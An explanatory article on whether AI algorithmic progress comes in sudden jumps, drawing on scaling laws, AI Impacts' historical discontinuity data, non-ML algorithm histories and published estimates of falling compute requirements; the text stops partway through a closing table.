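# How sudden past algorithmic advances in AI have been

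## What would count as a sudden jump in AI progress?

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means getting more out of the same amount of computing by using better methods, such as new designs for learning software and better ways of training it. Most estimates also count better data, which is why the research group Epoch AI prefers the name "software progress". Some people think a single new idea could make AI abruptly more capable. Others expect AI to keep improving gradually as researchers refine their methods and run them on more computing power.

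Whether AI progress is steady or sudden matters mostly because it affects how much time there is to prepare. If capability rises steadily, governments and companies can see roughly where it will be next year and act on that. A sudden jump would leave them little time to notice, let alone respond. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from the research project AI Impacts, lists outcomes that a jump would make more likely. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) In one, a single party gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. In another, a great deal depends on one moment of deployment. Both arguably need a large jump, so the case for planning around them depends on how likely a jump is.

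### Training, loss and scaling laws

Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the network on examples and adjusts those numbers to reduce its mistakes. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). By early 2026, the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

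Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns from a huge body of general data. The later stages, called post-training, shape how the model behaves and reasons. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through long chains of intermediate steps before it answers.

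Researchers score the result mainly by loss and by benchmarks. Loss is the model's average error when it predicts data it did not see in training, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks, such as a few hundred exam questions.

Loss falls with training compute in a remarkably regular way, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that regularity:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

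Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and a are constants that depend on the method. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts E at 1.9 for the web text it used, and reports an exponent a of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. With that exponent, ten times the compute cuts the loss above E by about 19%, and halving the loss above E takes roughly 1,700 times the compute.

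*Scaling laws* of this kind provide a baseline for identifying a jump. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an early paper on the subject, reported no deviation from straight power-law trends at the largest sizes it covered, but added that the trends must eventually level off because E is not zero.

### Putting a size on a better method

A new method might raise the score on one benchmark by ten points and lower the loss on another dataset by 0.1, and there's no obvious way to compare the two. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into training compute. They compare a model that uses the old method with one that uses the new method and the same training compute, C. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the new method's higher score. The compute-equivalent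 gain is C′/C, so if the old method would have needed five times the compute, the gain is 5.

For example, in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI asks how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. Multiplying such a gain by the compute actually spent gives what researchers call effective compute.

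An exact answer would require a larger old-style model that often nobody has trained, and then the best available figure is a lower bound. Toolformer, a fairly small language model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute, so they put the gain on those tests at more than 20-fold.

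In an ablation experiment, researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse the system performs, which shows what that component contributes. Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on small Transformers, varying one component at a time and measuring the compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

The gain from a new method can depend on how much compute is used. In the scaling law, a method that lowers A but leaves the exponent a unchanged saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If a method raises the exponent, the factor it saves grows with compute. For example, if a doubled from 0.05 to 0.10, every tenfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by ten. Such a method is a scale-dependent innovation. Developers can invent it in one year and get most of the benefit five years later, just by spending more on training.

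Figures from Gundlach and colleagues can't always be compared directly with these, because they define the gain in the opposite direction, as how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one. The two definitions agree when the gain is the same at every compute level, but when it grows with compute, theirs gives a smaller number at the same nominal budget.

### Four things that can be sudden

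Arguments about jumps often go wrong because people mean different things by "sudden". At least four things can be sudden or gradual, more or less independently of each other: the appearance of an idea, a gain in performance on one task, a drop in the compute needed for a fixed result, and a change in the rate of progress.

A new idea need not cause a jump in measured performance or change the long-run trend, even though nearly every idea is sudden in the trivial sense that its paper has a publication date. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) considers measurements by the evaluation group METR, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete and finds roughly exponential growth. On one reading, a series of separate breakthroughs has sustained that growth, and under the paper's own model the exponential ends if the breakthroughs stop. A smooth curve is therefore weak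 evidence against important new ideas, because it may include the effects of several.

Performance on a single task can jump while almost everything else improves slowly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Language models became sharply better at this once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. They say such jumps create "planning challenges", because it is hard to foresee when a strategically important ability will arrive.

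A large gain on one task may not extend to others. Davidson and colleagues estimate that InstructGPT, an OpenAI method that trains a model on human examples and human preferences, had a compute-equivalent gain above 3,900 at following instructions. On some other language benchmarks the gain was above 130, and on many there was none. Instruction-following alone would therefore have overstated the improvement in general ability. Extra training compute tends to help on most tasks, so a gain of 5 on one benchmark may reflect much less overall improvement than five times the compute would bring.

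Some sudden jumps on single tasks may come from the scoring. For example, a test might give credit only when all ten digits of an answer are right. If a model's errors on different digits are independent and its accuracy per digit rises gradually from 80% to 95%, its score on whole answers rises from 11% to 60%. Researchers still debate whether language models really gain some abilities suddenly or only appear to because of this kind of measurement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) acknowledges the debate but judges the overall trend steady enough for institutions to plan around.

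The compute needed for a fixed result is closer to what people worry about, at least when the result is a broad one. This measure tracks how much training compute developers need, from year to year, to reach the same level of capability. If that amount suddenly fell tenfold, a training run costing $100 million would cost about $10 million, and many more organisations could afford it. Leading developers could keep their old budgets and train more capable models.

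Finally, a trend break is a lasting change in the pace of progress, with or without a jump when it begins. AI Impacts examined land speed records and, treating them as a single linear trend, found no jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate. Yet the pace rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year around the arrival of jet-propelled cars. Sometimes a measure instead jumps once and then continues at its old pace. A jump matters more to someone who needs warning within the next year, but over a decade the change of pace usually matters more.

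### Counting a jump in years

A discontinuity is a single advance that puts a measure far above what its earlier trend predicted. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* expresses its size in years:

years ahead of trend = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly progress − years elapsed

If a measure had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, the old trend would put it at 610 now. If it instead stands at 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, which puts it 95 years ahead of the trend.

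AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "substantial" if it represents at least ten years of progress and "large" if it represents at least a hundred. It calls one "robust" only if a researcher judges that the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend, since departures from a noisy trend are unsurprising. Because the measure subtracts the elapsed years, catching up after a long stall does not count. First appearances are also excluded, because they would count as infinitely many years of progress even when they are uninteresting, as when the number of scooters of a particular brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production. AI Impacts applied these rules to 38 trends, mostly in older technologies, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) and found ten events that produced a robust discontinuity of at least a hundred years.

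Using the formula requires choosing how to measure "past yearly progress". Suppose the winning program in an image-recognition contest mislabels 40% of the pictures in the first year, 36% in the second and 18% in the third. Its error could reasonably be measured on at least three scales. On the raw scale, every percentage point counts equally, while on a logarithmic scale, every halving does. The reciprocal of the error rate is the average number of pictures the program labels per mistake.

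| Scale | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Progress, years 1–2 | Progress, years 2–3 | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 40% | 36% | 18% | 4 points | 18 points | 3.5 |
| Logarithm of error | −0.92 | −1.02 | −1.71 | 0.105 | 0.693 | 5.6 |
| Reciprocal of error | 2.50 | 2.78 | 5.56 | 0.28 | 2.78 | 9.0 |

The same three results are 3.5, 5.6 or 9 years ahead of trend, depending on the scale. Measuring by raw error also limits how far ahead of trend a result can be. A flawless program in the third year would have gained 36 points, which is nine years of progress at 4 points a year and so eight years ahead. No program could have reached the ten-year mark on that scale, while on the other two a flawless program would be infinitely far ahead.

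With so little data, a small change in one figure matters as much as the choice of scale. If the first year's error had been 38% instead of 40%, the third year would be 8 years ahead of trend on raw error, nearly 12 on the logarithm and 18 on the reciprocal, and two of the three scales would show a substantial discontinuity. Longer records have the same problem. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a steeper curve that also fits the earlier ships. A claim that an AI system "broke the trend" therefore means little without the scale and the period of history used to fit the trend.

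### From gains to years

Compute-equivalent gains fit into the same framework. Efficiency multiplies from year to year, so its logarithm is the natural scale, and a gain that arrives all at once is worth

years of progress = ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

One prominent central estimate is that efficiency triples every year for language models, though estimates vary greatly. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 3). If a year has passed since the last measurement, the new method is 1.1 years ahead of trend. A hundredfold gain, which would be extremely surprising for any one method, equals 4.2 years of progress. A method would need a gain of about 59,000-fold (3^10) to put the field ten years ahead in one step.

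In a slower field, where efficiency grows by 5% a year, a tenfold gain equals 47 years of progress and easily counts as a substantial discontinuity. AI's record may show few ten-year jumps partly because its trend is so steep that even a large advance can equal less than ten years of progress.

If efficiency triples every year, the hundred-year threshold corresponds to a gain of about 5 × 10^47. A method that good would replace a training run of 10^26 operations with much less than a single operation, which is impossible. An advance could therefore meet the threshold only if the old method levelled off short of the new result. No amount of extra compute would then close the gap, and the gain would have no finite value.

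Measuring a jump in years of progress is better if the worry is how much time people lose to prepare. When the field normally improves threefold a year, a sudden tenfold gain delivers about two years of progress at once. Expressing the size of the gain as a factor is more useful for judging what the first laboratory to have the method could do with it, because ten times the effective compute is a big step for that laboratory however fast the field was already moving.

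## How often have other technologies and algorithms jumped ahead of trend?

It's hard to judge whether a big jump in AI would be unusual without knowing roughly how often big jumps happen in general. AI records are mostly short, so the history of other technologies is a natural place to look for a base rate. From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts collected such histories for this purpose.

### A search for jumps

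The researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs, and offered a bounty, which Discover magazine put at $50 to $500 for a strong case. They received around ninety suggestions and never finished investigating about fifty of them. For the others, they looked for data on related measures. For the cotton gin, for example, they might look at cotton ginned per worker per day or the cost of ginning. They left out measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

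They then looked for jumps of at least ten years, classed those of at least a hundred years as "large", and judged which jumps were clear enough to count as robust. They treated the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential unless it was very clearly something else.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of a hundred years or more. Of the 88 jumps in total, only 20 were robust, and 14 of those were also large. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can affect several measures. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, two telegraph cables, a German long-range gun of the First World War, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor from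 1987.

About a third of the trends (32%) had a large robust jump. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years of data, and these jumps accounted for 14% of its total progress. AI Impacts calls its frequencies a "loose upper bound" for similar technologies because it chose trends that it expected to contain jumps. It is unclear how much lower the rate would be in a random sample of trends.

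### Bombs, cables and penicillin

Nuclear weapons are probably the best-known example. A standard measure of an explosive is how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. On this scale, the best explosives went from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years (Grace, 2020). The first atomic bombs then reached about 4,500. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts them around 7,000 years ahead of trend, and other ways of fitting the earlier data give more than 3,000 years.

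The figure is so large partly because explosives had been improving so slowly. The jump was a factor of about 2,250, which would equal only seven years of progress in a field whose efficiency tripled every year.

Nuclear weapons brought no clear jump in cost. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and the same energy from ammonium nitrate cost about $5,600. An early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to build, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs finished by 1946. AI Impacts considers this evidence weak, and the conventional prices cover only the explosive material, so they understate the price of a finished bomb. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* compares the atomic bomb with firebombing and estimates that nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper by 1950. If that's right, the cost advantage was large but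 took several years to develop.

People also use nuclear weapons as an analogy for a sudden takeoff in AI. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this analogy is about how quickly a single pile of nuclear fuel goes from almost inert to extremely reactive. The history of explosive power per kilogram doesn't show whether that change is fast or slow.

The transatlantic telegraph produced two of the ten events. Before 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. The first cable put the speed of a short message 2,085 years ahead of trend, and a second cable in 1866 was another 1,335 years ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

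Those figures are for a message of 140 characters. The first cable took about sixteen hours to carry a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The cable also failed after six weeks. The researchers had expected such a narrow measure to jump more than message speed in general, because it excludes methods that worked only over land or short distances, such as the telegraphs already in use on land.

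The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, is a clearer case of steady progress that doesn't show up in a measure until it crosses a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour. With enough range, it would have been only six years ahead of the ocean liners. By the time an aeroplane had the range, it was about four times faster than the liners, and AI Impacts puts it 351 years ahead of trend for the speed of delivering a military payload.

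Someone following the speed and range of aircraft might have seen that jump coming. Grace makes this argument about the first intercontinental missiles, which produced a similar jump in 1957. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, so once rockets were improving faster than planes, a jump was predictable.

Some famous advances produced no jump. Penicillin did not put US syphilis cases or deaths even ten years ahead of trend. Doctors already had an effective but much more unpleasant drug, and deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been widely used. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no ten-year jump in bandwidth multiplied by distance between 1840 and 2015, a period that runs from the early telegraph to optical fibre. The two AI cases in the collection, computer chess and the image-recognition network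 AlexNet, had no such jump either.

### Which measures jump

AI Impacts also sorted its trends by what they measure. A "feature" is something good that is far from the effort's overall purpose, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" is close to that purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day for a cotton gin. The researchers also separated products, which people use, from technical quantities such as the brightness of a lamp. The counts below include jumps that were not robust.

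| Type of measure | Trends | Trends with a jump of 10+ years | Trends with a jump of 100+ years | Total jumps of 10+ years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 13 (81%) | 11 (69%) | 73 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) | 8 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 (33%) | 0 | 2 |
| All other types | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 5 |

Product features account for 73 of the 88 jumps, while the six product-performance trends had two, neither of them large. Six trends is a small sample, and if the trends were independent, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 81% against 33% about one time in twenty. Chance would leave all six performance trends without a large jump about one time in 160, which is stronger evidence of a real difference. But the trends are not independent, because four of them track the heights of buildings and other structures, and the Eiffel Tower counts as a jump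 in three of those.

The difference has a plausible explanation. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, and that there are plenty of small ones to find. But a determined builder can push a single feature far ahead by sacrificing others. The German gun of 1918 fired shells higher than anything before it, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels and was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years.

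AI benchmarks probably include both types. A test of a single skill, such as adding long numbers or playing one video game, is a feature, and history gives some reason to expect jumps there. A test that tracks what customers pay for, such as fixing faults in software, looks more like cotton ginned per day. So does a model's average error on general text, since developers work on it directly and have many small ways to reduce it. A benchmark can also become a feature if developers train a model for it at the expense of the model's other abilities, much like the height reached by that gun.

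### Jumps and changes of pace

A jump may also be a sign of faster progress to come. Grace counted 15 trends that had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. The highest temperature at which one worked had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but a ceramic discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of that trend. Around then, the pace rose to 5.7 degrees a year. Explosives followed a similar pattern. The best nuclear weapons were 4,500 times as powerful as TNT for their weight in 1945 and 5 million times as powerful by 1960, an average increase of about 60% a year.

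But part of the overlap probably comes from the method. When a trend speeds up, AI Impacts keeps comparing new points with the old rate until the third point of the new trend. Airspeed records were rising by 16 miles per hour a year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards. If speed rose smoothly at the faster rate, a record set two years after the last one would represent 16 years of progress at the old rate, and would count as 14 years ahead of trend. A pure trend break can therefore look like a jump when the data are sparse.

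Other jumps were followed by long periods of little or no progress. By many measures, nobody built a larger ship than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. Nobody built anything more than 20% taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid until the Eiffel Tower.

Much of the published criticism of this work comes from the project itself. Grace calls much of the data at least somewhat unreliable and says the methods involve many judgements, though she expects the broad outlines to hold. The telecommunications page has carried a notice since January 2023 that it contains uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks are unlikely to affect the conclusion. Nuño Sempere has done some independent work. His *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* took up AI Impacts' public request for such research, and he has examined ship sizes and the time needed to travel round the world.

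The collection is decent evidence that narrow measures jump more than broad ones. It's a poor source of probabilities for AI, because it's easier to jump years ahead of trend in a slow-moving field.

### Algorithms outside machine learning

Other software is a closer comparison to AI than bridges and bombs are. Researchers can also run old and new programs on the same machine, which separates the effect of better methods from that of faster chips.

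Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected measurements for logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Progress was mostly incremental, and fairly smooth on the scale of years. She presents the report as a preliminary look, and warns that people tend to write about problems where progress has been unusually fast.

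The logic problems have some of the best data. Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, asks whether any setting of a group of on-off switches satisfies every rule on a list. Programs called SAT solvers compete on such problems every year or two. For 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive contests between 2007 and 2011, the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year. (The report's summary gives 5–15% for SAT as a whole, which doesn't match its own tables.)

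Progress on individual problems differed greatly from the average. One problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speed-up of about 16,000 times. Another problem in the same collection was still too hard for the solvers of 2008. The computer scientist João Marques-Silva chose these problems to illustrate fast progress, and it's unclear what hardware he used, so they are weak evidence of the typical rate. But they do show that solvers can improve suddenly and greatly on single problems while improving only modestly on average.

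Factoring is harder to interpret. The largest number anyone had factored grew steadily, by about 5.5 digits a year, from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. But the computing time used to set a record had grown about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware.

The best long-run data on practical software may come from optimisation. Linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints, and mixed-integer programming does the same when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many lorries to send. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold et al., 2022) compared programs from the start and end of that period. Better algorithms made linear programming about 9 times faster and mixed-integer programming about 50 times faster, while hardware became about 20 times faster.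 Spread evenly over twenty years, the gains from algorithms were about 12% a year for linear programming and 22% for mixed-integer programming.

Results varied enormously between problems, and Koch and colleagues think their averages considerably understate the progress. The old programs could not solve many of the problems that the new ones can, so there are no old times to compare with. A method that makes such problems solvable may be worth far more than one would guess from its average speed-up.

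Earlier estimates were much higher. Grace found that some mixed-integer solvers had roughly doubled in speed every year, on problems that had attracted attention because of their progress. Doubling every year for twenty years would make a solver about a million times faster. The two estimates cover different periods, so the pace may have slowed, but the way Grace's problems were selected probably explains some of the gap. Gurobi (2017), a company that sells these solvers, reports that one planning problem with about 1.6 million variables took 1.5 hours to solve in 1997 and 59 seconds in 2003. It also reports little progress in linear programming since 2004.

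Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined far more problems and found much jumpier progress. Their paper, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms. Each family contains the methods that solve a given problem exactly, such as sorting a list by comparing its items. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it changed how the worst-case number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. Going from n² steps to n log n counts, but halving the number of steps does not.

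By this standard, the average family had improved only 1.44 times since its first algorithm. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by an average of more than 1,000% a year, typically because a new method replaced one whose running time grew exponentially. Sherry and Thompson describe algorithmic improvements as "large, but infrequent", in contrast with the smooth progress of hardware.

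One family of algorithms finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list of n numbers. The first method, from 1977, needed about n³ steps. Within two years computer scientists had reduced this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 they reduced it to n, where it has stayed. For a list of a million numbers, the number of steps fell about a trillion-fold in five years.

The size of a gain depends heavily on the size of the problem. For one family of algorithms, which searches a collection for the closest match, the improvement is 15-fold with a hundred items and about 4 million-fold with a hundred million. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. The share of families that improved faster than hardware rises from 18% at a thousand items to 43% at a billion. The gains from scale-dependent innovations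 in AI depend on training compute in much the same way.

Grace's finding of smooth progress is compatible with Sherry and Thompson's finding of rare leaps, because they measured different things. Solvers get faster through many adjustments that don't change their worst-case performance. Sherry and Thompson exclude these adjustments, so the progress they record necessarily comes in steps. They also exclude approximate methods, which rules out most of what neural networks do. Machine learning seems closer to the solvers, because it advances through many partial improvements and is measured by average scores.

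### A leap in theory

A better growth rate can also be useless in practice. Since 1990, theorists have known ways of multiplying very large matrices (grids of numbers) in fewer steps, but Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation, because the fixed overheads are huge. They think such cases are exceptions. For the 65% of families where they could count the steps in full, adding the overheads barely changed the result.

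The newest example, from October 2026, concerns 3-SAT, a form of SAT in which each rule names at most three switches and at least one of them must be in the position the rule requires. With n switches there are 2^n possible settings, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical as n grows. Faster methods existed, but their running time still grew exponentially in the worst case. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that this was unavoidable: for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest problems.

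The hypothesis is false. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had found an algorithm that beats the supposed limit. A day later, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented another, found by an internal Anthropic model. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n as problems get larger. This is about as big as sudden changes in knowledge get in theoretical computer science. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments lost their support at once.

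A theoretical improvement in an algorithm need not change practice. Suppose the old method takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 2^(1000√n). The new method is faster only when n is above a million, because only then is 1000√n less than n. At that point both methods need about 2^1,000,000 steps, which is more than any computer will ever perform.

OpenAI's algorithm has a far higher threshold. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate how large a problem must be before the algorithm does anything cleverer than trying every possibility. For the version in the main text, a problem needs at least 2^(10^10) variables (the switches). A version in an appendix has a lower threshold, but it still tries every possibility when a problem has fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the rules). That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms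 in the observable universe has about 80.

Sherry and Thompson count the effective improvement from a new method as zero if the problem is still too large to solve. By the same reasoning, the effective improvement from OpenAI's algorithm is zero for every problem that could fit in a computer's memory. Engineers with real SAT problems have no reason to use it instead of their existing solvers.

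## How fast has the computing needed for a given result fallen?

Published central estimates suggest that the training compute needed for a fixed result has been falling by a factor of between 1.7 and about 60 a year. The estimates differ partly because they cover different fields and periods, and partly because researchers used different methods and counted different things as progress. Researchers often report a halving time instead of a yearly factor. If the compute needed halves every T months, it falls by a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, so a halving time of eight months means a factor of 2.8 a year.

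### Retraining old and new networks

One way to measure the fall is to choose a result and find the least computing needed to reach it at each date. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, chose the accuracy of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs in a collection called ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown retrained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each had used by the time it matched AlexNet. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which works out to a halving every 16 months, or a 1.7-fold reduction each year.

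The study found almost the same pace for a harder target. The computing needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a 2015 network, halved every 17 months. For machine translation it fell much faster, by a factor of 61 in three years.

The 44-fold figure is sensitive to details of training. A small change to how quickly the networks adjusted their parameters often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet also trained for longer than it needed to. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, its accuracy would have been 78.8%, and the total gain would have been 30-fold.

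The choice of target can matter even more. Old networks can reach an easy target with a little extra compute, so newer methods look only modestly better. The same networks might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, in which case nearly all the progress is attributed to better methods. Epoch AI estimates that this choice alone can change the measured pace about tenfold.

This method also measures progress only after somebody first reaches the result, so it leaves out AlexNet's own contribution. Hernandez and Brown suspect that the biggest savings often come before that point. They guess that an earlier game-playing method could easily have needed 1,000 times as much compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the first program to play at a high level. If they're right, this method misses many of the most sudden gains.

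### Adding a date to the scaling law

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, instead fitted a formula to about a hundred image-recognition networks at once. They found that the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That is a 2.5-fold reduction per year, with a range from 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They started from a scaling law that separates the size of a model from the amount of data it learns from:

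L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss and E the irreducible loss, as before. N is the number of adjustable numbers (parameters) in the model, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data worth more as time passes:

effective N = N·e^(g_N·(Y − Y₀))

effective D = D·e^(g_D·(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of efficiency. Putting the effective values into the first formula gives the augmented scaling law:

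L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−α_year·(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−β_year·(Y − Y₀))

Here α_year is α times g_N, and β_year is β times g_D. For two models with the same size and amount of data, the formula predicts a lower loss for the later one.

A computer finds the constants that best predict the recorded losses. (In the preferred version A and B differ between test texts, and E is zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it.) The researchers then work backwards. Dividing α_year by α gives g_N, and dividing β_year by β gives g_D. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

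halving time = ln 2 ÷ (g_N + g_D)

The fitted values were 0.068 for α, 0.004 for α_year, 0.040 for β and 0.036 for β_year. These give a g_N of about 0.06, a g_D of about 0.90 and a halving time of just under nine months. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median of 8.4 months. Nearly all of the gain appears as better use of data, but the split between g_N and g_D is unreliable, because neither α_year nor β_year differs clearly from zero on its own, and when one comes out high the other comes out low. Only their combined effect is reasonably stable. The formula also can't separate better data from better ways of learning from it.

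The first version of the paper gave a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. After updating their data, Ho and colleagues widened this in the published version to a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months, or an improvement of 1.5- to 64-fold a year. The narrower range is still cited. Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite a 2024 study for an improvement of 2- to 6-fold a year, which matches the old interval.

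The researchers also tried the simpler method on the same data. The compute needed to match a well-known language model halved every 5.9, 6.9 or 14.9 months, depending on which of three models they chose. They were cautious about long extrapolations. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not directly observe a gain close to that size, partly because nobody trained huge models with 2014 methods.

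### Estimates since 2025

Average error on old Wikipedia articles says little about whether a model can write software or solve a physics problem. Benchmarks of such skills tend to last only a year or two before the best models score close to full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale of capability. On this scale, a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. They then related capability to compute:

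capability = k·ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is how much capability rises as compute grows, and b is the quality of the methods. k was estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family share methods and data but differ in size. Its average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

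Small errors in k change the estimated rate a lot, because k is in the denominator of an exponent. For the three families, k was 0.20, 0.18 and 0.12, which gave rates of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year. With statistical error included, the range was 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold a year.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, returned to the simpler method with models from 2023 to 2025. He chose a score on an index that averages ten benchmarks and listed, in order of release, the models that reached it. He kept only the models that used less training compute than every earlier one on the list, and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. Then he repeated this for other scores.

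The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by how much he trusted each line was about 60-fold. But the lines ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The line for one low score is based on only three models and gives 70-fold a year. Leaving out one model can change that to as little as 1.2-fold or as much as 10 million-fold. The method also selects the model with the lowest estimated compute at each level, so a model whose compute has been badly underestimated is likely to determine the trend.

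Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that such a wide spread suggests the method is unreliable. He suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training were largely responsible for the result. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average fell to 44-fold, and Shah withdrew that part of his objection. Their expectations were closer than the argument suggests. Scher's central forecast was that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model a year later would fall 20-fold, and Shah's was about 13-fold.

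Anson Ho surveyed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess, including post-training, was that the computing needed for a given result falls 10-fold a year. He also listed an estimate from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). More recently, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pooled four estimates and found a much slower fall. It gave the most weight to the computing needed to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, which had fallen about 3-fold a year. The other three estimates are for training.

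| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | None |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1.4–8 |
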